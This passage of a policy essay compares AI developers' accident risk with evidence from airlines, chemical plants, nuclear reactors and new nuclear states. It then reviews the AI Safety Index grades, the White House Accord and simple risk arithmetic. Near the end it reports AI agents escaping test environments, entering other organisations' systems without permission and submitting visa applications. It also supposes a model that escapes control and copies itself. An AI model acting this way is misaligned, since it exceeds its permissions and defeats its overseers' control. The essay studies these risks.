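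An established airline could have suffered a similar fire, since part of the danger came from a type of cargo hold that other airlines also used. The hold had no smoke detector, because regulators assumed that a fire there would run out of oxygen. A fire that probably started in a hold of this general type had killed 301 people on a Saudi airliner in 1980. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, told the FAA in 1984 that such holds should have fire detectors. After the ValuJet crash, the NTSB criticised the airline and its contractor, and also the FAA for failing to act on earlier oxygen-generator fires.

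The reforms that followed were slow. An FAA task force made 31 recommendations in September 1996, and its leaders expected the agency to carry out most of them within six months. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's 90-Day Safety Review* (1998) found that only nine were complete after a year and a half. Closer surveillance of every new airline for its first five years was not due until October 1999.

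### Accidents per plant and accidents per tonne

A large chemical plant has more pipes, tanks and workers than a small one, so it may have more accidents in a year but fewer for each tonne it produces. Suppose a large plant has an accident every five years on average, and ten small plants that together produce the same amount each have one every 20 years. The large plant has four times as many accidents as any one of the small plants, but the ten small plants together have one every two years, which is two and a half times as many as the large plant for the same output.

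The United States has unusually complete records of chemical accidents. After the 1984 chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, Congress required plants that hold more than a set amount of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to file a risk management plan and a list of their accidents over the previous five years. *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* describes the first round of reports, from more than 15,000 sites.

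Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003), in *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release*, used these reports to study how the number and severity of accidents between 1995 and 1999 varied with a plant's size, the danger of its chemicals and processes, and the regulations it had to follow. A large plant may have more accidents only because it holds more dangerous material, so the effects of size and hazard need to be separated. Even if larger plants still had more accidents after that separation, they would be worse per tonne only if accidents rose faster than output.

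Accidents are also very unevenly spread. Between 2004 and 2013, the programme covered 1,465 chemical manufacturing plants, and 258 of them (18%) reported a total of 530 accidents. If every plant had faced the same risk, about 30% would have had at least one. Some plants were therefore much more likely to have accidents than others, whether because they were careless, larger or doing more hazardous work. A regulator that divided its time equally among the plants would spend most of it on those that reported no accidents.

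### Reactors, owners and designs

Nuclear power provides evidence on a different question, whether an industry learns more slowly when it is split among many companies. In *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing*, Lester and McCabe (1993) compared the United States, where many utilities ran reactors of several designs, with France, where designs were highly standardised and several reactors commonly shared a site. They concluded that American plants performed considerably worse because of this fragmentation. Staff who run several similar reactors at one site can apply what they learn from one to the others.

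Lester and McCabe measured how well the plants operated, not how often they had accidents. Safety problems often force a reactor to shut down, so the two are probably related. But operating figures may not reflect the main drawback of standard designs, the risk that plants share the same flaw.

The American industry later became less fragmented. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market. By 2011, three companies controlled more than a third of nuclear capacity. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2011) associated these changes with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors had fewer and shorter shutdowns.

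Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold, although some people had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money. These reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious violations and fewer sudden changes in power that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation, even though the reactors were producing more electricity.

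In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The safest conclusion is that the sales did not make the plants noticeably more dangerous. We can't tell from the sales whether having fewer owners made the plants safer, because prices and incentives changed at the same time.

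In a summary of the research for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) explains why profit might have encouraged safety. A reactor is very profitable while it runs, so its owner loses a lot of money if the regulator shuts it down. This incentive works only if the regulator is willing and able to shut reactors down. Hausman also warns that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, and that owners are not liable for the full cost of one. Fires and minor malfunctions are useful evidence only if they become more common as the risk of a meltdown rises.

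### Firms and accidents missing from the records

Comparisons between old and new firms can mislead because the old ones are survivors. Suppose half of new airlines are careful and have one accident per million flights, while the other half are careless and have four. If they all fly equally often, the average is 2.5. If the careless ones all go out of business within five years, the average will fall to one. Experience will seem to have cut the accident rate by 60%, even though no airline has learned to fly more safely.

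Survivorship is a real concern with airlines, because most of the 19 newcomers that Barnett and Higgins studied had gone out of business by 1991. Rose's result on fatal accidents comes from comparing experienced airlines with less experienced ones, so survivorship could explain part of it. The result on incidents is less vulnerable because it comes from comparing each airline with itself over time. In the chemical industry, plants that closed before the first reports were due did not have to file one, and plants with less than a set amount of a chemical are missing from the data.

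Reporting bias affects the incident figures most. An airline can leave out a near miss more easily than a crash, and the most careful airlines may report the most. Rose found that international flights had a 35% higher risk of accidents than domestic ones but only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents, probably because airlines failed to report incidents abroad, where the FAA was less able to check.

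Nuclear operators differ in the same way. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* notes that French operators report about 12,000 events a year to their own authorities, who classify 600 to 800 as significant for safety. Almost none appear in the main international database. French reactors would therefore seem to have hardly any problems judging by that database, but might seem unusually dangerous to someone comparing French national records with those of a less open country.

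Inspections can create a similar bias against newcomers. The FAA took action against new airlines for breaking rules about twice as often per flight as against established ones, but it also inspected many of the new airlines more often, so it had more chances to find violations.

### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The airline studies offer some evidence that newcomers have serious accidents at a higher rate per unit of activity than established airlines. Estimates range from no difference to about 14 times the rate, and a few companies account for most of the gap. If the same were true of AI developers, the increase in total risk would depend on whether a developer's chance of an accident rises with its activity.

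Suppose eight leading developers each have a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident in a year. Another 39 developers are three times as dangerous per unit of activity but do only a fiftieth as much, measured in training runs, agents or computing power. Each of the 39 then has a 0.06% chance of an accident, and together they raise the chance of at least one accident from 7.7% to 9.9%. But if the danger comes from having a powerful model, however little it is used, each of the 39 has a 3% chance and the total is 72%. An airline with two aircraft can't have as many crashes as one with 500, but a small AI company could lose control of a single model that then copies itself.

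The aviation studies may also understate the danger from newcomers in AI. A new American airline needed two approvals before its first flight. One set of officials judged whether it had competent managers and enough money, and another checked its aircraft, manuals and staff. The companies in these studies had all passed those tests, whereas a new AI developer doesn't have to pass a comparable one before it trains its first model.

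The benefits of experience may not carry over to AI either. The airlines in Rose's sample had about eight accidents for every fatal one, which gave them many chances to learn from mistakes that killed nobody. They also flew the same aircraft for decades. The DC-9 that crashed in the Everglades was 27 years old, and mechanics had known the type for at least as long. AI developers can learn from near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in, but the lessons from one model may not apply to its replacement a few months later, and nobody could learn from an accident that left no survivors.

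If the FAA officials' theory about growth is right, a developer's age may matter less than how quickly it expands. ValuJet took two and a half years to grow from two aircraft to 50, and its ability to supervise contractors did not keep up. An AI developer, whether a newcomer or one of the largest companies, can start thousands of additional agents in a day. An established developer whose use of AI grows faster than its ability to supervise it could therefore face the same problem as a new airline.

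## Accidental nuclear use by new nuclear states

No nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion by accident, so researchers can't compare the accident rates of old and new nuclear states as economists did for airlines. Political scientists have instead argued for more than forty years about what to expect from new nuclear states. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

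A fire or a crash might set off a weapon, or an officer might launch one without permission. A government might also launch one because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Both sides in the debate treat this as an accident, even though the launch would be deliberate, because it would be based on a mistake.

The best-known opponents in this debate are the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that the slow spread of these weapons might make the world safer. Sagan disagreed, and they answered each other in a later book with the same main title (Sagan and Waltz, 2003).

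### Why small arsenals might be safe

Waltz thinks the common view, which he sums up as "More is therefore worse", ignores how strongly fear affects governments. On that view, each new nuclear state adds another chance of an accident, and unstable states add more than stable ones. Waltz replies that a country could expect retaliation if its warhead hit a neighbour by mistake, so it has "every incentive" to look after its weapons. The country also needs skilled scientists and engineers to build them, or technicians to maintain any it buys.

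A small arsenal should be easier to control than a large one. Waltz imagines a country with ten real bombs and ten dummies. An enemy that can't be sure of destroying all the real ones has good reason not to attack, so the country doesn't need thousands of weapons or plans to launch them within minutes. Jordan Seng developed this argument in *Less is More* (1997), which deals with command and control, meaning how leaders guard their weapons and order their use. A government with few weapons needs few people to handle them and can supervise those people closely.

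Karl (2001), in *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia*, reports the further argument that simple nuclear forces have fewer ways to malfunction. India and Pakistan had no advanced early-warning systems, so a faulty satellite or radar could not give either country a false warning of incoming missiles. After both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, pessimists expected them to deploy assembled weapons and prepare to fire at the first sign of an attack. Three years later, both apparently still stored their warheads apart from their delivery missiles and aircraft. In India, at least three agencies had to cooperate to assemble a weapon.

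New nuclear states can also learn from the older powers, as India did, partly by choosing not to copy them. Its prime minister said that India did not need the command systems or huge arsenals of the Cold War. Waltz adds that the older powers got through their early years safely, when their weapons were crude and their relations were at their worst. He sees no reason why newcomers should find it harder.

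### Why organisations might fail anyway

Sagan accepts that no government wants a nuclear accident, but he argues that the military organisations handling the weapons may not act as the government wants. They rely on fixed routines, and their members have careers and budgets to protect. If commanders blame junior staff for every mishap, junior staff will stop reporting mishaps, even though the country would benefit from knowing about them.

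Sagan also expects new nuclear states to have worse equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design used so much uranium that the bomb would always have been close to going off. One inspector would not have wanted to be nearby if it fell off a desk. Rich countries may also start with crude designs, but they can afford to replace them sooner.

Secrecy makes such faults harder to find. Most countries that built nuclear weapons after the first five did so covertly, which limited outside scrutiny and often ruled out full-scale tests. South African engineers judged that their first device, which they had never tested, fell short of their own safety standards. Peter Feaver, another pessimist, warned that secrecy could also leave leaders seriously mistaken about what their own weapons could do.

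New nuclear states often have less time to check a warning of attack. In the early Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had hours, because bombers had to cross oceans or the Arctic. Long-range missiles cut this to about 30 minutes in the 1960s, and missile submarines to less than ten in the 1970s. By then both countries had decades of experience. India and Pakistan share a border, so they had only minutes from the start.

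A government that fears a sudden attack on its capital may authorize officers in advance to fire. Saddam Hussein did this during the Gulf War with 50 chemical warheads and 25 missiles carrying biological weapons. The officers were to fire at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad, and the loss of all contact with the capital might have convinced them. During the war, American bombs blew up an ammunition store near Basra. The explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it was nuclear.

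Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the always/never problem. Leaders want their weapons always to work when ordered and never to work otherwise. Locks and separate storage help prevent accidental or unauthorised use, but they could also prevent retaliation if an enemy killed the leaders first. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* reduces the choice to when a state removes these controls and lets whoever holds the weapons use them. A country with few weapons and a stronger neighbour may feel it has to remove the controls early in a crisis. Even the best electronic locks can only delay someone determined to get past them.

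Political unrest adds to these dangers. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the head of China's weapons programme had a missile fired 800 kilometres across the country with a live nuclear warhead. He knew the risk but wanted a visible success to protect the programme from political radicals.

### Two theories of accidents

Waltz and Sagan disagree partly because they expect different things of organisations in general. Researchers who study dangerous technology are similarly divided between high reliability theory and normal accident theory.

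High reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as the crews of aircraft carriers. Its supporters think an organisation can become extremely safe if it installs backups for its safety devices, learns from its mistakes and trains its members to put reliability first. Like them, Waltz is confident that people with enough reason to avoid accidents will find ways to do so, though he does not rely on this research.

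In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands, which Perrow calls interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to notice a fault and stop it. A large nuclear arsenal ready for immediate launch has both features.

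Sagan uses the theory to explain why each remedy can fail. An organisation may hide its mistakes instead of learning from them, and a strong culture can lead its members to put loyalty to colleagues above honesty with outsiders. Backups can create new dangers because they make a system more complicated.

His example of a dangerous backup is the American radar station at Thule in Greenland, which watched for Soviet missiles. If contact with Thule failed, commanders would not know whether the equipment had broken or the Soviet Union had destroyed it. They installed sensors to detect a nuclear explosion there, and also kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check on the station. The bomber carried nuclear weapons. If it had crashed and caused a nuclear explosion, the sensors would have reported a nuclear attack. In January 1968, a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs did crash near the base. The ordinary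 explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that the conclusions of high reliability theory are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

But normal accident theory does not clearly favour the pessimists. If complexity and tight coupling cause accidents, the most dangerous arsenals are the large ones kept ready to fire, and these belong to the oldest nuclear powers. Ten disassembled bombs in a guarded store are neither complex nor tightly coupled. Sagan accepts much of this. He thinks safety problems stay mostly dormant while a new state keeps its weapons disassembled, but will emerge quickly once it deploys them. He recommends that the United States and Russia copy some of the new nuclear states by keeping very small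 arsenals, with the parts stored separately and civilians in charge of the warheads.

### Near misses at the oldest powers

The near misses we know most about happened in the United States, the country with the longest experience of nuclear weapons. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) draws on formerly secret American archives. Several of its cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Sagan retells these cases in the debate with Waltz.

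At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California. It then launched the tenth, without a warhead, because a test was scheduled. Nobody in charge considered that Soviet intelligence might have noticed the warheads and could take the launch for an attack. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them on their own. Someone altered the evidence before a later investigation, so senior commanders never learned of the rigging.

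On 28 October, the North American air defence command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Its staff learned the report was false only when no explosion followed. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack. The military did not change the procedures behind any of these three incidents, and American forces repeated many of the same risky practices during a nuclear alert in 1973.

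On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

These cases are good evidence against the idea that experience brings safety. By 1983, the Soviet Union had owned nuclear weapons for 34 years. Sagan also concludes that if such incidents happened in the United States, which had a professional military under firm civilian control, new nuclear states should do worse.

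Sagan's conclusion is harder to apply to new nuclear states with small arsenals. The false alarms required a warning system, and the officers in Montana could rig their missiles only because the missiles were armed and ready to fire. A country with a few disassembled bombs and no warning satellites could not make most of these mistakes. His conclusion is stronger if new states build larger forces and keep them ready for launch, as the superpowers did.

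### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan provide the best evidence about new nuclear states. They have fought each other repeatedly, and both have had nuclear weapons since about the end of the 1980s.

Karl concluded in 2001 that events so far had matched the optimists' predictions far better than the pessimists', but described one incident that supports the pessimists. In May 1998, as Pakistan prepared its first nuclear tests, its government came to believe that India was about to attack its nuclear sites. Pakistan put its forces on high alert, armed strike aircraft, aimed missiles at India and threatened massive retaliation. American officials quickly dismissed the fear. It is unclear whether the aircraft or missiles carried nuclear weapons, or whether Pakistan invented the threat to excuse its tests. If the fear was genuine, the incident shows that a country can have a false alarm without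 an advanced warning system.

Karl also doubted India's safeguards. The agency that made its nuclear cores had a notoriously poor safety record and answered only to the prime minister, and the government had recently exempted its military reactors from independent safety reviews. Strict civilian control kept the weapons away from the armed forces, but it also meant that military units had not practised handling them. In a crisis, inexperienced people might have to assemble and move the weapons in a hurry.

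The clearest accident came on 9 March 2022, when India launched a cruise missile by mistake. It flew for a few minutes and came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan, near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India gave no public explanation for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An inquiry found that staff had not followed standard procedures, and in August the government dismissed three air force officers.

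A pessimist would have predicted much of this, including the broken procedures and the slow explanation to a neighbour that had minutes to react. But Pakistan did not fire back, and India runs its nuclear forces through a separate chain of command, so a mistake with a conventional missile could not by itself launch a nuclear one. Inexperience is also hard to blame, because India had had usable nuclear weapons for more than thirty years. Pakistan might have shown less restraint if the launch had happened during a crisis.

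India may also be moving away from keeping its warheads separate from its missiles. It now has more missiles sealed in canisters with their warheads already attached. A launch error with one of those would be much more dangerous.

### Eighty years without an accidental explosion

No new nuclear state has ever used a nuclear weapon by accident, and optimists about proliferation can cite this record. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf, 2002) explains that the record does little to resolve the debate, which is about whether a rare event will happen eventually.

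Knopf quotes Feaver as saying that a theory that correctly predicted peace 99.5% of the time would belong in the social science hall of fame, but the other 0.5% would still matter enormously. If each crisis between nuclear states had a 0.5% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would be a 95% chance of getting through ten crises without one, and the theory would look excellent. Over 100 crises, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 39%. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

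Nuclear states have gone roughly 500 country-years without an accidental nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, the yearly chance could still be as high as 0.6% per country, or about 5% for all nine together. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for only about 100 of those years, so the yearly chance for each of them could be as high as about 3%. Their record is too short to show whether they are safer or more dangerous than the rest.

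Near misses can't easily fill the gap, because countries differ so much in what they reveal. American cases dominate the list partly because the United States has opened many of its archives. Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992) notes that reliable information about new states' systems was scarce, so Feaver had to reason from general principles instead of cases. Pakistan could have had more near misses per warhead than the United States, or none at all. Openness can make a country look dangerous, as with French nuclear reactors. Even the American record is incomplete, since the officers in Montana almost went unnoticed.

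### Weapons, readiness and rivals

Much of the disagreement is about what new states will do with their weapons, which the number of states doesn't show. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) argues that insecurity comes from a country's nuclear posture, meaning how it deploys its weapons and plans to use them, rather than from the spread of weapons itself.

How a state handles its nuclear weapons does not depend closely on how long it has had them. Britain has had nuclear weapons since the 1950s, yet the crews of its missile submarines can fire without a code from the government. South Africa was a new nuclear state, but it kept each bomb in two halves in separate vaults. Pakistan stores its weapons partly disassembled in peacetime and plans to assemble them quickly in a crisis, so its risk of accidental use could change within days while the number of nuclear states stayed at nine.

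The number of ready weapons may therefore be a better measure of exposure. Sagan argued in *On the Brink* that no American policy required keeping more than a thousand nuclear weapons on a hair trigger. If a disassembled weapon is a hundredth as likely to cause an accident as one that is ready to launch, ten new states with 20 disassembled weapons each would add as much risk as two ready weapons. An existing power that put another 100 weapons on alert would add 50 times as much. The factor of a hundred is invented, but the existing power would add more risk as long as a disassembled weapon was less than half as likely to cause an accident as a ready one.

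Accidental war also requires an enemy, so risk may depend on pairs of states. N states form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so nine states form 36 and ten form 45. If every pair were equally dangerous, risk would grow faster than the number of states. But most pairs have no serious quarrel. France's bomb did not create a danger of accidental war with Britain, whereas Pakistan's meant that two neighbours with an unresolved war over Kashmir both had nuclear weapons. Waltz replies that nuclear weapons made even bitter enemies such as the Soviet Union and China more cautious.

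Caution about a large war can also make small ones seem safer. Knopf writes that Pakistani officials thought their nuclear weapons would stop India from using its full strength, which encouraged them to support fighters in Kashmir. In 1999, the two armies fought near Kargil, and at least 1,000 people died. Both countries reportedly raised the alert level of their nuclear forces. One week of such a crisis may carry more risk of an accident than many quiet years, though it counts as only a small fraction of a country-year.

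A count of AI developers has the same weakness, because it leaves out how many agents each one runs and whether staff must approve risky steps.

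## Whether smaller and later AI developers take less care

The basic formula uses the same yearly accident rate for every developer. Suppose instead that three careful developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a year, and seven careless ones each have a 3% chance. The probability that all ten avoid an accident that year is 0.995³ × 0.97⁷, or 79.6%, so the chance of at least one accident is 20.4%. That chance would be 19.2% with only the seven careless developers and 1.5% with only the three careful ones.

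The average rate for the ten developers is 2.25%, and the basic formula gives the same total of 20.4% with that rate. But using the average to estimate how much the next developer would add gives 1.8 percentage points, when a careful developer would add 0.4 and a careless one 2.4. Making one careless developer careful would lower the total by about two points, more than closing all three careful ones would.

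These rates are invented. No one has measured the accident rates of real developers, so the evidence is about their precautions, mostly the ones they choose to publish.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a detailed comparison of nine leading developers. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators but no fixed weights. One of the experts was David Krueger, the critic of marginal risk. The institute converted the grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas. It published these results in July 2026:

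| Developer | Country of owner | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | F | D− | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
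| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The last three columns are the most relevant to accidents. They cover how developers test their models, what they promise to do about dangerous ones, and how they plan to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. The other areas include different concerns, such as misuse. For example, xAI failed on current harms partly because people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children. xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in risk assessment and safety frameworks, although its overall grade was lower.

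Low grades can also reflect how little a company discloses. The four companies with the lowest overall scores are the four that did not return the survey, and returning it was one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor safety practices from poor disclosure, and that it has to take companies' official reports as true. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a policy position rather than a precaution.

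### Frameworks and tests

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not, though reviewers gave some credit for signing general safety commitments and for the dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

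Developers may not follow the frameworks they publish. Few of these frameworks set numerical limits, so outsiders often can't tell what evidence would make a developer act. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's internal safety advisers. xAI's framework doesn't establish who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, and reviewers considered its limits effectively non-binding.

The leading developers have also weakened their promises. Anthropic had committed to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, but now says only that it will consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its requirements if rivals don't have similar ones, and Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that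 the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

Conditional promises link one company's precautions to another's, so a careless newcomer near the frontier could give established developers a reason to take less care too. If the three careful developers in the example let their rates double to 1%, the total would rise from 20.4% to 21.6%, with no change in the newcomers' rates.

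The amount of testing that developers disclose when they release a model varies in much the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish structured tests of dangerous capabilities, including tests on versions of a model without its usual refusals, which show what it could do if its restrictions failed. Meta has expanded its testing but remains somewhat behind these three. xAI gave no results on whether its model could carry out AI research, and the other four companies disclosed almost nothing substantive.

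Even leading developers test too late to prevent some accidents. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other developer explained how its outside testing related to internal use. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was still unreleased, so testing that finished just before release would have been too late to prevent it. Almost no developer arranges a fully independent check of its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers.

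Results from the models also suggest a gap between developers. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) reports that an independent tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as agents, and that open-weight models did worst. These results are closer to evidence about accidents than published policies are. But open-weight developers are not all small or new, so the results don't show that size or inexperience is the cause.

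### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of protection that the Accord calls for. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

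None of this is legally binding. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only a start.

The original text had no deadlines, but in early December the White House announced some, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an internal monitoring team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

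The Accord's signers are Nvidia and the same five companies that had already published safety frameworks. It could still improve their practices, especially at xAI, whose framework provides for no audit or oversight body. But it doesn't cover Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. An agreement that halved the accident rates of only the three careful developers in the example would lower the total risk from 20.4% to 19.8%. Halving the rates of the seven careless developers instead would lower it to 11.4%.

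The Accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race, although audits could lead companies to put more effort into safety. In the scenario that starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan estimates that requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5%, would lower the chance to 53.6%. Also adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1%.

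### Size, age, wealth and country

The nine companies in the index are a poor sample of small developers. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly because they had built some of the most capable models, so it left out most of the 47 language model developers that the OECD counted. Nobody has graded those developers in the same way. They might be more careless than Mistral, or cautious but publish little.

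Wealthy companies do not always get good grades. Meta and Alibaba, two of the world's richest technology companies, scored 1.32 and 0.87. Kulp reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) that Meta had also received some of the worst grades on existential safety in the previous edition. Anthropic came first, ahead of much larger companies such as Google.

Age is more suggestive, because the three failing companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, are also the three youngest, all started in 2023. If age had nothing to do with the scores, the youngest three of nine companies would have only a one in 84 chance of taking the bottom three places. But with so many characteristics to compare, one of them could easily line up with the scores by chance. The pattern was also weaker in the December 2025 edition, in which xAI came fourth. The Independent reported that Alibaba Cloud, part of a much older company,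 came just behind DeepSeek at the bottom. Anthropic has the highest score even though it began six years after OpenAI.

American companies in the index averaged 1.78 in July 2026, and Chinese companies averaged 0.74. But the five American companies are also the five on Epoch AI's list of the largest users of computing power, so the scores alone can't show whether the gap is due to nationality or resources. xAI doesn't fit either explanation, since it is American and has a large supply of computing power but received a failing grade.

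Reporting customs also differ between countries. American companies tend to publish their own safety policies, while Chinese companies operate under binding laws, local rules and technical standards. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer. The reviewers still thought the Chinese companies relied on regulation more than they led on safety. A company that complies with strict rules could be careful without publishing much, but outsiders would struggle to confirm it.

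### Developers under one person's control

Some people who follow AI safety suspect that developers do worse on safety when one person controls them. They contrast Meta, xAI and DeepSeek with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where control is more widely shared. One possible reason is that the people who gain sole control of an AI company tend to be unusually willing to take risks or optimistic about safety. A group is also less likely than one person to adopt an extreme policy.

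An extreme policy could be a very careful one, but careful developers cannot fully offset reckless ones. Suppose three developers under shared control each have a 1% chance of an accident per year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 3%. If the three instead had owners with very different attitudes to risk, and rates of 0%, 1% and 5%, that chance would be about 6%. The careful owner can lower its developer's rate by only one percentage point, which is too little to offset the four points that the reckless owner adds.

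Individual control may matter, but so far this is a conjecture. In the July 2026 scores, the three developers under one person's control averaged 0.81, compared with 2.32 for the other three. But the idea came from looking at those six companies, so their scores are hardly an independent test of it. Mistral has several founders and substantial outside investors, yet it scored lower than any of those six. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with the same people in charge.

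### Accidents at the highest-rated developers

The companies with the best grades have disclosed many of the known cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks note in *AISN #79* (2026) that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. By the end of September 2026, according to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. In October, Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications.

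These cases don't prove that the highest-rated developers are the most dangerous. Those developers have some of the most capable models, run many tests, and may be more willing to admit mistakes, as French nuclear operators seem to be. Lower-rated companies have accidents too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute mentioned an incident at Alibaba Cloud in which an AI agent acted without permission, and they thought the company had handled it properly.

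The incidents do show that a developer can get good grades and still fail seriously, because it can have a well-designed process and ignore the results. OpenAI shared the highest grade for risk assessment, but Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Meta has a reasonable policy for protecting staff who report dangers, but reviewers marked it down for enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company.

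Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also criticized Anthropic, which had the highest score. They noted that nobody independent had audited its safety tests. One called its plan for limiting extreme risks sensible but "entirely inadequate". Several thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that can improve itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it. The institute advised Anthropic to set numerical limits in its safety framework and take prevention as seriously as detection.

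Even the best-rated developer's precautions lack independent confirmation. Mistral and DeepSeek disclosed too little about their testing for reviewers to assess it, so we can't say how much worse their actual precautions are. Nobody can convert the index into accident rates either. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but its yearly chance of an accident is not necessarily one eighth of Mistral's.

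### Care and capability

An accident rate depends on how dangerous a developer's models are as well as on how carefully it handles them. Let h be the yearly chance that a developer's models do something that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped them, and let m be the chance that its precautions fail to stop them. Then

p = h × m

Suppose h is 10% for a frontier developer. If its precautions fail 5% of the time, its accident rate is 0.5%. A careless developer with equally dangerous models and a 30% failure rate would have an accident rate of 3%, six times as high. But if the careless developer's models were weaker and h were only 1%, its rate would be 0.3%, lower than the frontier developer's, because its precautions would be six times as likely to fail but its models would be ten times less dangerous.

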